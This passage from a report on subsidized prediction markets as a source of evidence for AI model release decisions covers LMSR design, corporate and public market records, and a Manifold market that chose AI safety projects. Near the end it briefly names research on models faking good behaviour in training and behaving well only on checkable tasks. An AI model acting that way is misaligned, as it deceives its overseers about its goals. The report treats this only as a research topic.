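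Fast agents could also take the reward for work they didn't do. If they can read the red team's results before the team has traded, they will move the price to 40 cents first and leave the team with nothing for its $20,000 test. The team would then have no reason to run another. The sponsor should withhold each finding from the agents until the team that produced it has had a chance to trade.

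## Markets inside companies, governments and research programmes

A safety market would probably run inside an organization, with invited traders and confidential questions. Companies have run markets like this since the late 1990s. *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (Strumpf, 2009) reports that more than a hundred firms had tried one by 2009. Few made them a lasting part of their decision-making. A market can fail because too few people trade, because its prices are wrong, or because managers ignore prices that are right. A larger subsidy helps mainly when too few people trade.

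Some early trials were not much bigger than a market of twelve evaluators. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) quotes a 2004 review of markets at Siemens and Hewlett-Packard that had 20 to 60 traders each. The Siemens market predicted that a software project would miss its deadline while the firm's planning tools still showed it could be met. Hewlett-Packard's market forecast printer sales better than the company's own process. Both firms used real money and subsidized the traders by giving them a starting portfolio or matching their deposits.

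### Google, Ford and Koch

The most detailed records come from three larger markets, which Cowgill and Zitzewitz analysed trade by trade in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013). The 2013 draft names the third firm as Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes basic materials, but the version published in 2015 keeps it anonymous.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
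| Mechanism | Order book | LMSR | LMSR |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | 58 chosen employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades per question | 262 | 62 | 9 |
| Reward | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | Several $100 gift cards | Publicity for the best traders |
| Squared error against the company's experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

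The last row needs careful reading because the experts were not equally hard to beat. Ford employs people to forecast weekly sales, and the market beat their official forecasts at the time they were issued. That is a demanding test, but it covered only six vehicle models over 13 weeks, and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.104). Google and Koch had no official forecasts to compare, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred the experts' beliefs from the thresholds those experts chose when writing the contracts. A product manager asked to split possible user numbers into five equally likely ranges may not have spent long on it.

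Koch's market is the most like a safety market. It had a few dozen invited traders and an LMSR, and trading was very thin. On more than half of the questions where one outcome was clearly better for the company, every contract had five trades or fewer. Prices were still well calibrated from the start, meaning that events priced at 30 cents happened about 30% of the time.

This is encouraging, but less so than it looks, because nearly all of Koch's questions were about outside events, such as commodity prices and elections, on which there is plenty of public information. The staff also set opening prices carefully, and a market with little trading will look well calibrated if it opened at a good estimate. The 8–9% improvement is a better measure of what the traders added. A developer should judge its own market in the same way, by how much the final price improves on the opening one.

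Koch also got 57 of its 58 invitees to trade without paying them anything. They averaged 220 trades each (about four a month), compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford. Cowgill and Zitzewitz take the high participation as a sign that management emphasized the market. If so, having a senior manager ask about the price every week may attract more traders than adding a few thousand dollars of subsidy.

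### Optimism about the company's own work

In Google's internal prediction market, contracts on the outcomes that were best for the company were priced about 10 cents too high, after allowing for other biases. Almost all of this optimistic bias came from questions about whether projects would finish on time, where the error was about 24 cents. The bias was small and uncertain for questions about demand and product quality, and it was reversed for questions about outside news.

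A release decision is much more like a project deadline than like the price of oil. Taken at face value, an error of 24 points would be enough to hide a 20% risk of an incident.

In Google's internal markets, people working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success. They may have wanted to impress management, or they may have believed the project would succeed. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Google's share price rose by 2%, prices for good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 points, and the effect quickly disappeared. People trying to impress management probably wouldn't have changed their bets with the share price. New employees, most of them straight from university, were also unusually optimistic.

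Programmers at headquarters tended to bet against the optimism and made money doing so. By the end of the sample, the bias had mostly disappeared. Experienced traders had learned to bet against it, and people who kept losing had stopped trading.

This improvement took two and a half years and 70,000 trades. A market on a single release might last six weeks, so a developer can't wait for its traders to learn. It could give them practice questions that settle quickly. It should also recruit people who know the technology but don't work on the model. Outside evaluators fit that description fairly well, unless they depend on the developer for future access.

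Ford had a similar problem in a market that resembles betting on a deeper evaluation. Employees traded on whether car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would win enough support from a focus group. Ford showed every feature to a focus group whatever its market price, so it never had to cancel any bets. Trading prices averaged about 11 cents more than the contracts paid. In particular, features with mixed support among employees seem never to have reached the threshold, and traders didn't anticipate this.

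Each feature attracted about 125 trades, so thin trading doesn't explain the error. The opening price of 50 cents doesn't fully explain it either, because the error persisted after dozens of trades and in contracts with plenty of both buying and selling. The data cover only the first 15 days, after which Ford began paying traders according to final market prices, so nobody knows whether the forecasts would have improved. The published abstract mentions an optimism bias only at Google, but the draft reports one at Ford too.

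Ford sensibly combined the market prices with its focus group results, because focus groups are small and their results are noisy. A safety sponsor could combine market prices with evaluation results in the same way. Suppose the market implies a 40% risk, and the deeper evaluation in the earlier example then finds nothing. If the evaluation's errors are unrelated to the traders' evidence, the remaining risk is 6.6%. A developer that ignored the market and started from its own 10% estimate would put the risk at 1.2%.

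### Setting b for the traders a market has

*Hanson's Automated Market Maker* (Berg and Proebsting, 2009) describes lessons from the many markets Microsoft ran on Hanson's market maker. It calls the choice of b "a vexing problem". Prices swung wildly when b was too small, and traders became frustrated when it was too large because nothing they did seemed to move the price.

Their rule of thumb is to estimate how much money all the traders together could spend, and then decide what the price should be if they spent it all on one outcome. If that total is K, the opening price is p₀ and the target price is p₁, then

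b = K / ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)].

Suppose each of the twelve evaluators has $5,000, and the sponsor wants the price to rise from 10 cents to 99 cents if they all bet everything on an incident. Then b is about $13,300, and the sponsor can lose at most about $30,700. A single evaluator can raise the price to 38 cents by betting everything on an incident, but can lower it only to 6.9 cents by betting everything against one. A sponsor that cares about reassuring evidence should therefore calculate how far bets can lower the price as well as raise it.

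This rule sets b by what traders can afford, which may give a value far from the one needed to pay for their research. In the earlier example, b had to be about $318,000 to make a $20,000 test worthwhile. With that b, if all twelve evaluators each bet $5,000 on the same side, they could raise the price only to about 25 cents. The sponsor would have to find richer traders, lend them the deposits, or pay for the test some other way.

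Most companies avoid the deposits by handing out play money, which they later convert into prizes. Berg and Proebsting warn that a prize for the top trader encourages wild bets. Awarding raffle tickets in proportion to winnings avoids this, but traders were annoyed when someone with a small balance won. Microsoft sometimes compromised with a large raffle prize and a small prize for the top trader. Google's raffle was worth only $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter.

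Berg and Proebsting started with a small b in markets where they couldn't predict participation, then raised it as money came in. They kept the changes small and infrequent so that traders would not think the market was changing radically. Each increase also raises the sponsor's possible loss, as shown earlier.

If the market maker's software rounds share quantities or costs in the trader's favour, someone can repeat a sequence of trades and slowly drain money from the market maker. Berg and Proebsting solve this by always rounding in the market maker's favour.

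Even with a market maker always ready to trade, people forgot about the markets. Activity jumped when a market opened or a reminder went out, then fell until the next reminder. Microsoft began rewarding people for visiting the site, whether or not they traded. With twelve evaluators, it would be simpler to hold a short trading session after each important test result.

### The cost of people's time

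Staff time can cost more than the subsidy. Yagudin and colleagues estimate that the hours employees spent on Google's first market were worth about $1.5 million (range $50,000 to $15 million). Over the ten quarters that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied, the prizes came to about $100,000. Per question, that is about $370 in prizes and, using the $1.5 million estimate, about $5,600 in wages.

In the safety market too, the evaluators' time would probably cost more than the subsidy. If twelve evaluators each spend four hours on it at $200 an hour, their time costs $9,600. The sponsor's expected maximum loss is $3,251, with b at $10,000 and an opening price of 10 cents. A developer that wants a cheaper market should reduce the evaluators' hours before it cuts b.

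Most of that time may also go to people who add little to the price. Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Price formation in field prediction markets*, studied real markets that used an LMSR and looked for traders whose trades brought new information into the price. These informed traders were a small minority, and the others traded much like people with no information. The markets that included informed traders forecast better.

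The operator doesn't need to know in advance who the informed traders are, but somebody still has to invite them. If one potential evaluator in ten were informed, a group of twelve chosen at random would have a 28% chance of containing none. A larger subsidy can't make up for that, because it would only offer more money to people who have no information to add. The developer can best guard against this by choosing evaluators who have run different tests on the model.

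### When managers don't want the answer

Google's first market influenced at least one decision. The company had failed for six straight quarters to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and traders kept betting that it would fail again. After a senior manager remarked on the bets at a company-wide meeting, management changed what it was looking for in a candidate and filled the job that quarter. Ford has said that it dropped the vacuum cleaner and a bicycle carrier because of trading in its market.

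Cowgill and Zitzewitz, however, know of four companies where senior management had a market shut down or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle that they are not free to name. The managers didn't want these markets even though the markets had traders and at least one seems to have been right.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest three reasons that have some merit. Management may already have known about the problem, in which case the market mainly revealed it to everyone else. Optimistic employees may work harder. A chief executive may also prefer to be judged by an outcome that could be blamed on bad luck than by a forecast recorded beforehand.

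The last reason applies especially to safety. If the market price implies a 40% risk of an incident, the developer releases the model anyway and an incident follows, the price becomes evidence against the developer. A developer that foresees this might never open the market, or might close it at the first warning. An outside sponsor can keep the market open when the developer would rather not know the risk, and this is a stronger argument for outside sponsorship than any saving on the subsidy.

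Google's second market, Gleangen, shows that a market can also be popular but have little influence. A group of employees launched it in 2020, and by December 2021 more than 10,000 people had made over 175,000 predictions, according to *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021). The Lifeboat Foundation's biography of Gleangen's creator, Dan Schwarz, says it grew to over 15,000 users, with more than 1,000 trading each month. It matched traders with each other and had no subsidized market maker, which is reasonable with so many people. Schwarz and Taylor describe its first 200 probability forecasts as fairly accurate.

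However, employees told Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that they saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to it. Its most popular use seemed to be guessing when people would have to return to the office.

Part of the reason was that the market could not cover what executives most wanted to know. In *My Conversation with Hal Varian* (Cowen, 2019), Varian, then Google's chief economist, explained that the company's first market left out the most useful questions, such as whether an acquisition would go through, because anyone who saw the price would become an insider under securities law. That market covered over 60% of Google's quarterly goals, but not those that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

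A safety market faces the same difficulty, since news that a major model may not be released could move a developer's share price. Strumpf explains that play money helps with gambling law, but the market may still create new insiders under securities law. A market with twelve traders is easier to manage than one with 10,000, because the developer can apply the same restrictions on buying and selling its shares to all twelve and to the few managers who see the price.

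### What a larger subsidy could fix

Yagudin and colleagues wrote their report for the lending company Upstart and advised it not to set up an internal market. They are much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why. They also belong to a forecasting consultancy, and consultancies are among the alternatives to internal markets that they discuss. But several of their explanations match what market organizers have described.

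Good questions are hard to write. A question has to matter to a decision, be something employees know about, and have an answer that nobody can dispute. Even the answer to "who will control the US Senate" depends on how one counts independents and tied votes. Gleangen let anyone propose questions, which a team of moderators then had to repair. In an interview with Collier in *Behind the scenes*, Schwarz called question writing one of the major bottlenecks in forecasting, and described a good question as one where forecasters keep changing their minds as they learn more. Money helps only if the sponsor spends it on question writers. Raising b makes a badly written contract more expensive and gives traders more reason to argue about how it settles.

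Poor software was another complaint, and it is probably the easiest to fix. Schwarz and Taylor say a small team built Google's platform in less than a year. An LMSR market for one contract and twelve people takes far less work.

The social problems are harder. A market produces losers, who then have to work with the winners. It can embarrass managers whose confident plans prove to be poor forecasts, and Strumpf expects middle managers to resist anything that threatens their control over what executives hear. Larger prizes could even increase resentment. Yagudin and colleagues add that if a market made decisions 20% better, the company might not notice the improvement, and so would stop paying for the market.

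Markets also tend to depend on a few enthusiasts. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when the company stopped collaborating with outside academics, and Google's first market wound down after its founders left. A developer that wants a market for every major release would need to make somebody responsible for running them and provide a budget that doesn't depend on one person's enthusiasm.

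To stop managers from ignoring the price, the sponsor could decide in advance what the price will trigger. For example, the developer could promise to explain in writing why it is going ahead, or to pay for a further test, if the market closes above 20 cents. Unlike the refund rule discussed earlier, this doesn't punish traders for giving a warning. It would also leave a record of whether managers responded to the price.

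### Markets run for governments

Governments have had the same trouble, along with political opposition. In 2003, the US defence research agency DARPA tried to set up a market for geopolitical forecasts, but the project ended soon after it caused an uproar in Congress. Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that opponents objected to letting people bet on national security and said that it could even help terrorists. A contract that pays out if an AI model causes deaths would invite the same reaction, but one on the result of a deeper evaluation would be easier to defend in public.

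The US intelligence community later ran an internal market for staff with security clearances, so it is one of the closest parallels to a market on confidential safety evidence. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market's prices with the community's written analysis on 99 events. The reports rarely gave probabilities, so readers had to estimate what each one implied. The market was more accurate than those estimates. Some of its advantage may come from the vagueness of the reports, which a developer could avoid without a market by asking its evaluators for probabilities.

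Two projects at George Mason University tried Hanson's idea of a joint market across many questions. DAGGRE competed in the IARPA tournament, and its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology. Both used an LMSR that let traders bet on how one question depended on another, with software that avoided listing every combination of answers. They showed that such a market can run with real users. SciCast closed in 2015 when its government funding ended.

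Schwarz's Asterisk essay *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) reviews the experiments at Google, Microsoft and the CIA, across the wider US intelligence community, and among British government analysts. Schwarz judges that some were more successful than others but all were small.

### Betting on whether findings replicate

Markets on scientific replication are the best available model for a safety market settled by a deeper evaluation. Researchers bet on whether a published result will hold up when another team repeats the study, usually with a larger sample. The traders are experts, the replication costs much more than the forecast, and its result settles the contract fairly clearly.

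*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) reports two rounds of markets on whether psychology studies would replicate, run with a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). The rounds had 47 and 45 active traders, each with $100 to invest. In the first round, which covered 23 studies, the traders' starting money came to about $200 per study. Counting a price above 50 cents as a prediction of success, the markets correctly predicted the results of 71% of the 41 completed replications. A survey of the same people before trading gave correct predictions for 58%.

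The markets' advantage over surveys shrank as more evidence arrived. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects covering 103 findings. About half of the findings replicated, and the markets predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, compared with 0.56 for the average survey answer, so a sponsor that had only asked the experts for their probabilities would have learned nearly as much.

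The small difference makes sense because the traders mostly had the same evidence. They could all read the original paper, check its sample size and judge whether the claim was plausible. Few of them would have run a new experiment to win part of a $100 stake. Replication markets therefore show that experts can forecast the result of an expensive test, but they provide little evidence about whether a subsidy can pay for new research or persuade traders to reveal private findings.

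The psychology traders were also too optimistic. The average final price was 55 cents, but only 39% of the findings replicated. Experts judging their own field seem to share some of the optimism Google's employees had about their own deadlines. AI evaluators might instead be too pessimistic, since many chose the work because they worry about AI, but no comparable record exists to check this.

The 73% figure doesn't apply to rare harms. When about half of the findings fail, a forecaster who always gives the same answer is right about half the time. If one model in ten fails its deeper evaluation, a forecaster who always predicts a pass is right 90% of the time but never gives a warning. A developer should measure how often the market price rose before a failure, which would require testing dozens of models.

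A later programme, SCORE, came closer to the scale a developer might need. DARPA funded it to collect forecasts on about 3,000 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, although researchers would repeat only a small fraction of the studies. One of its teams ran markets in which traders didn't know which claims would be tested, much like the earlier suggestion of drawing one safety question in ten for a deeper evaluation.

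## Public trading platforms and their questions about AI

Public platforms have the traders that many internal markets lacked. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) calculates that people traded about $28 billion on Polymarket and $24 billion on Kalshi from January 2024 to March 2026. Both platforms use order books, although theory favours a subsidized market maker for small markets.

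Exchanges have little reason to subsidize a market, mainly because nobody is paying for the forecast. An exchange earns money from trading and doesn't need to know who will win a football match. It depends on dealers, traders who make a business of posting offers to buy and sell. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, point out that dealers on an order book trade only at prices they expect to be profitable, whereas anyone who funds an LMSR has to accept whatever prices its formula gives.

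Polymarket used an automated pool before it moved to an order book. Until late 2022, anyone could put money into the pool and earn a share of its trading fees, typically 2%. When a question settled, one side's contracts became worthless, and the pool tended to be left holding them. Singh (2025), in *Market Making Mechanisms and Liquidity Dynamics in Blockchain-Based Prediction Markets*, found that these losses wiped out most of the potential profit and that supplying liquidity was significantly more profitable on the order book. The sponsor of a safety market, by contrast, intends to lose money to people who know more, as a way of paying for their information.

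### How dealers avoid informed traders

Zang and colleagues examined 738,393 trades made over about 24 hours in Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall in the next five minutes. The regular dealers made 91.4% of their profit at settlement and the rest from buying and reselling beforehand. They mostly bought whichever side was underpriced and held it to the end, and their holdings won 56.8% of the time. Dealers made $45,300 that day, while ordinary traders lost $66,700. A record of 588 million trades across the whole platform shows the same pattern. Zang and colleagues also cite other work which found that dealers sharply reduce their offers when a five-minute market is about to close and the result is still in doubt.

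They explain this with a model in which an order book and an LMSR offer the same contract. Dealers post their prices before some news arrives and can't withdraw them. Suppose everyone knows that the red team's test will move the risk of an incident from 10% to either 40% or 4.7%. A dealer who has offered to sell at 15 cents loses 25 cents per contract, on average, if the risk rises to 40%. To avoid such losses, dealers sell only at 40 cents or more and buy only at 4.7 cents or less. The red team can't profit at those prices, so it trades on the LMSR, which is still quoting 10 cents. Anyone who reads the midpoint of the order book as a probability sees about 22%, which is above the developer's cut-off even though nobody has learned anything yet.

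The part about the LMSR is only a model, because the detailed trading data include no automated market maker that informed traders could have chosen. The model also assumes an opening price of 50% and lets each informed trader buy only one contract, and five-minute Bitcoin bets are very different from a year-long safety question. But the model does show that an order book needs people who overpay for the side they favour, because its dealers profit from them. A safety market lacks such people, since a sponsor choosing twelve expert evaluators would try to avoid inviting them.

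Order books also work poorly for questions with many possible answers. Someone who buys one contract on every answer is certain to receive $1, so the set should cost $1. Zang and colleagues reconstructed 16,036 such questions on Polymarket and found that the cost of the set rises with the number of answers, by about 8 cents between two answers and eight. In autumn 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had eight possible answers, and buying all eight cost $1.14. The midpoints between the buying and selling prices added up to about $1.01, so most of the excess came from the gap between those prices. An LMSR's prices always add up to $1, which is useful for a sponsor that wants to ask which of several harms will happen first.

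### Why contracts on rare events are thin

A few popular questions attract most of the trading. The top 1% of Polymarket's events account for 64% of its volume, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026). Risk.net reported in *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* that most professional trading firms are holding back because liquidity is patchy and the law is uncertain. Baird-Remba (June 2026) reported in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use* that patchy trading in contracts on financial events gave trades an outsize effect on prices.

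Contracts on rare events are the hardest to trade. A person who sells an incident contract at 5 cents must lock up another 95 cents until settlement. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (Li, Chaliasos and Xu, 2026) examined active Polymarket markets with one side priced below 5 cents. In 93% of them, a trader could not buy 100,000 contracts on that side for less than twice the midpoint price. Outside the most liquid quarter of these markets, even 10,000 contracts cost 6.6 times the midpoint. At a midpoint of 2 cents, that is $1,320 instead of $200. An LMSR with b = $10,000 would charge $338 for the same contracts, but its sponsor would have to risk $39,120.

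Small trades are expensive too. Dubach (2026) studied 600 Polymarket markets in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*. The typical gap between the midpoint and the price a trader could get was about 4% of the midpoint near even odds, and 13% to 18% for contracts below 10 cents. If the midpoint is 5 cents, an evaluator has to believe the risk is at least 5.7% to 5.9% before buying makes sense.

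Li and colleagues propose a shared reserve to back contracts on many rare events. With 100 independent events, each with a 2% chance of happening, one dollar of reserve could support about $55 of contracts, because very few of the events are likely to happen together. In return, traders accept a small chance that a winning contract pays less than a dollar.

This would appeal to a sponsor with many safety questions, but AI harms may not be independent. Two models that share much of their training could fail in the same way, and the reserve would then run short when incidents were most common. The design also requires someone to supply the starting probabilities. Li and colleagues intend it to add liquidity to markets that already have a price, so it wouldn't replace the market maker in a safety market.

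### Simpler automated market makers

Some platforms chose a constant-product market maker over the LMSR as their automated market maker. It holds a pool of "yes" and "no" contracts and keeps the product of the two quantities constant after every trade. If someone spends $100 on "yes", the program turns the money into 100 contracts of each kind, then swaps the "no" contracts for more "yes" contracts from the pool. This leaves fewer "yes" contracts in the pool, so their price rises.

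Gnosis, whose software Polymarket originally used, explained why it preferred a constant-product pool to the LMSR in *On-chain automated market makers for prediction markets*. The LMSR's logarithms are expensive to compute on a blockchain. A pool also lets anyone add or remove money at any time without moving the price, whereas in an LMSR this would mean changing b. Shabashev (2025), in *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets*, adds that it is hard to choose b for many different user-created questions, and that many ordinary users find a pool easier to understand. These are good reasons for a public platform, but they hardly matter to a developer running one market for twelve people on its own computer.

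Manifold uses a modified formula,

yᵖ × n¹⁻ᵖ = constant,

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts in the pool and p is the opening probability. With the ordinary formula, a sponsor who wants to put $100 into a market opening at one-third has to keep 50 of the "no" contracts out of the pool. With Manifold's formula, the whole $100 goes in.

Both versions are forms of the logarithmic-utility market maker that this report compared with the LMSR earlier. Under Manifold's version, the sponsor can lose at most what it puts in, and can lose all of it whichever way the question resolves. The table compares two ways to spend the same average amount on an incident contract that opens at 10 cents.

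| | LMSR, b = $10,000 | Manifold's formula, $3,251 in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Most the sponsor can lose if there is an incident | $23,026 | $3,251 |
| Most it can lose if there is none | $1,054 | $3,251 |
| Average of the two, weighted by the opening price | $3,251 | $3,251 |
| Contracts needed to move the price from 10 to 20 cents | 8,109 | 1,959 |
| Expected profit from that move if the risk is really 20% | $444 | $117 |

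With the smaller worst-case loss, a sponsor worried about rare harms no longer has to hold $23,026 in reserve, but the red team's reward for a correct warning falls by about three-quarters. The LMSR's large possible loss funds that reward, so a developer that mainly wants to hear about danger should probably accept the risk of that loss.

Constant-product pools have another weakness when a question has more than two possible answers. Once one answer becomes impossible, a trader with enough money can take nearly the whole pool without knowing which of the remaining answers is right. In a discussion of the Gnosis proposal, a participant calculated that an LMSR with three equally likely answers would lose only 37% of its funding in this way. A constant-product pool would therefore be a poor choice for a question about the month of the first incident, because each month that passes without an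 incident rules out one answer.

### What the exchanges pay for liquidity

Markets with order books still need a subsidy, which the large exchanges provide by paying dealers to keep offers open. The exchanges' published rules give some idea of what liquidity costs.

| Programme | What earns the money | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* | Offers close to the best prices, with enough contracts on both sides | $1 to $1,000 per market per day |
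| Kalshi's *Volume and Liquidity Incentive Program* (2025) | Trades at prices between 3 and 97 cents | At most half a cent per contract |
| Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program* | Meeting agreed quoting requirements | Set by auction |
| Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* | Offers close to the midpoint | Set separately for each market |

Kalshi checks its order books once a second and pays less for any time when either side has too few contracts on offer. Polymarket checks once a minute and pays more for offers closer to the midpoint. If offers up to 3 cents from the midpoint qualify, one 1 cent away earns four times as much as one 2 cents away.

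Polymarket set aside up to $300,000 in one month for dealers in five-minute Bitcoin contracts. That is about $9,700 a day, three times the expected maximum loss on the incident contract over its whole life. According to Shabashev, Polymarket has also paid 4% a year to people holding positions in certain long-term political markets, the same remedy suggested earlier for evaluators who would have to keep deposits in a year-long contract.

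Even with these payments, liquidity can depend on very few dealers. In Kalshi's auctions, dealers name the smallest payment they would accept for keeping a group of markets liquid. Kalshi requires the dealers it pays to quote both buying and selling prices continuously during set hours, with a limit on the gap between the two. In June 2026, Kalshi listed nine such groups of markets, including oil prices and New York's hourly weather. Six had one paid dealer, and the other three had two.

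Both platforms limit rewards for contracts on rare events. Kalshi's volume rewards exclude trades below 3 cents. Polymarket normally gives partial credit to a dealer who makes offers on only one side of a market, but gives none if the midpoint price is below 10 cents. To earn Polymarket's rewards on a contract on a 1% risk, a dealer would therefore have to offer to sell it as well as buy it, which ties up far more money than offering only to buy.

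Outside sponsors can now pay Polymarket's dealers directly by adding to the usual rewards for a particular contract, according to TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* Polymarket's US exchange also lets anyone sponsor liquidity in any market, as van Haaster reports in *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*. A regulator or charity could sponsor a public question about AI this way. Exchanges regulated in the US must file their incentive programmes with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, whose staff warned in August 2026 that deficient filings could delay review, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*.

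A sponsor could instead spend the LMSR's expected maximum loss, $3,251, on dealer rewards over six weeks. That is $77 a day, well within Kalshi's range. The sponsor's cost would be fixed, and the dealers would carry the risk of a large loss. But the sponsor would pay the $77 even on days when nobody learns anything, and dealers could cancel their offers once they suspect that the red team has found something. An LMSR avoids both problems, so it seems a better use of the money for twelve evaluators with private evidence.

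### Whether more trading makes prices more accurate

Mancino and colleagues ranked 679 of Polymarket's largest markets by popularity, measured by dollars traded, number of trades and number of traders. A week before settlement, the price was within 25 cents of the final payout in 152 of the 171 most popular markets (89%) and 363 of the other 508 (71%).

This is weak evidence that more trading helps, because the measure favours questions with obvious answers. A price of 40 cents always counts as a miss, even if 40% is the right probability. An incident contract priced at 10 cents would count as accurate whenever there was no incident, whether the true risk was 1% or 20%. The less popular markets still averaged almost $6 million in volume, so the comparison provides little evidence about thin markets. Mancino and colleagues say their accuracy figures apply to deep markets and not to the whole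 platform.

*Price as Focal Point* (2026), however, describes a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 US elections. PredictIt, a smaller site with tighter limits on each trader's position, was more accurate than Kalshi and Polymarket. Polymarket was the least accurate despite having the most trading. Critics objected that the accuracy measure was unfair to confident forecasts that turned out to be right. The critics instead tested whether betting on a forecast would have made money, and found that markets did better than statistical models in many of the election contests.

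*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, found that forecasts were more accurate in markets with wider gaps between buying and selling prices. It attributes this to obscure questions attracting specialists and few casual bettors. This is encouraging for a small market among experts, although some of the questions in those markets may have been easier.

Who trades may matter more than how much they trade. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), people who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume in Kalshi's 2024 election markets, and men for 97%. Half of the traders were under 30, yet prices showed no obvious bias towards the traders' own demographic groups. A safety market therefore doesn't need a representative group of evaluators. But the heavy traders on a public platform are still a large group.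 The top 1% of Polymarket's wallets, about 31,000 of them, account for 79.2% of the money.

Prices in heavily traded markets can also be biased. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%, and that the size of the error varies with the subject, the time left before the market resolves, and the size of trades.

### Public questions about AI

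Commercial questions about AI are fairly easy to write, because a company's valuation or release date eventually becomes public, but they don't always attract much trading. Polymarket's question about Anthropic's valuation had a volume of $319,365 in autumn 2026. The site displayed a probability of 7% for the answer "$2.00–2.25 trillion", but a trader would have paid 11.1 cents to buy it and received only 3.2 cents for selling it. A developer with a 5% cut-off could not have used these prices, because 5% lies between them.

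Bets on disease outbreaks give some idea of how the public might trade on a rare AI disaster. After hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic that year at 19%, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. The estimate later fell to 5%, with about $14 million traded. An infectious-disease researcher called the chance "very, very low", and an epidemiologist suggested that the bets partly reflected public anxiety.

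Betting against a rare event requires a large deposit, which discourages people from correcting a price that is too high. Prices did better on whether 2026 would be the hottest year on record. The probability was 34% on Polymarket and 32% on Kalshi, compared with a climate scientist's projection of 28%. Traders in that market could follow public temperature data, but the public has no comparable data on an unreleased AI model.

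| Question | Platform | Volume | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be? | Polymarket | $319,365 | The valuation range, or no IPO by the end of 2027 |
| Will there be a hantavirus pandemic in 2026? | Polymarket | About $14 million | A declaration by the World Health Organization |
| Will this AI safety project produce a paper? | Manifold | Play money | A paper on a public preprint server within nine months |

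*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Sentinel, considers putting $1 million of liquidity into each of 100 Polymarket questions about the future of AI. It suggests linking the forecasts to action, for example by releasing $100 million in emergency funding once the forecast chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage reaches a set level. The author thinks the project would be worthwhile if funding were abundant, but doubts it is the most efficient way to spend $100 million on forecasting.

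If the $1 million were the maximum loss of an LMSR opening at 10%, b would be about $434,000. That is more than the $318,000 needed to make the red team's $20,000 test worthwhile, so the subsidy could in principle pay for new research. If the money were instead paid as rewards on an order book, most of it would go to dealers. The emergency fund would give people hoping to receive the $100 million a strong reason to push the price up, so its payout should depend on more than a single market price.

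In a comment on the essay, a reader notes that nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction. A trader who expected extinction would have no reason to buy the contract, so a low price would give little information about the danger. Contracts on smaller incidents avoid this problem, as long as the exchange and its traders are still around to settle them.

### A market that chose AI safety projects

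One market has influenced real decisions about AI safety research, though not about releasing a model. In September 2025, the start-up Geodesic announced that it would use Manifold to choose projects for MARS, a training programme for AI safety research in Cambridge, England. Geodesic wrote in *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) that it knew of no earlier public use of a decision market to choose specific research projects.

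Geodesic proposed nine projects in three groups, and planned to pick the one with the best forecasts from each group after about two weeks of trading. Traders forecast five things about each project:

- whether it would lead to a post on the forum LessWrong within six months that gained at least 50 upvotes in its first month
- whether such a post, if there was one, would gain at least 150
- whether it would produce a paper within nine months
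- whether a leading machine-learning conference would accept the paper, if there was one
- whether the paper would receive at least ten citations within a year

The winning projects were about whether a model that fakes good behaviour in training keeps its original goals, whether language models can monitor their own internal probabilities, and whether models learn to behave well only on tasks that people can check. Geodesic cancelled the bets on the other six, so traders could earn nothing by correctly predicting that a rejected project would have failed. Its announcement did not include the size of any subsidy or the number of traders.

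The main criticism was about how Geodesic combined the forecasts. It averaged them as they stood, even though some applied only if a paper appeared. A commenter asked about a case like this one:

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a paper | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of conference acceptance, if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of ten citations, if there is a paper | 50% | 100% |
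| Average under Geodesic's rule | 60% | 73% |
| Average chance that each result actually happens | 53% | 20% |

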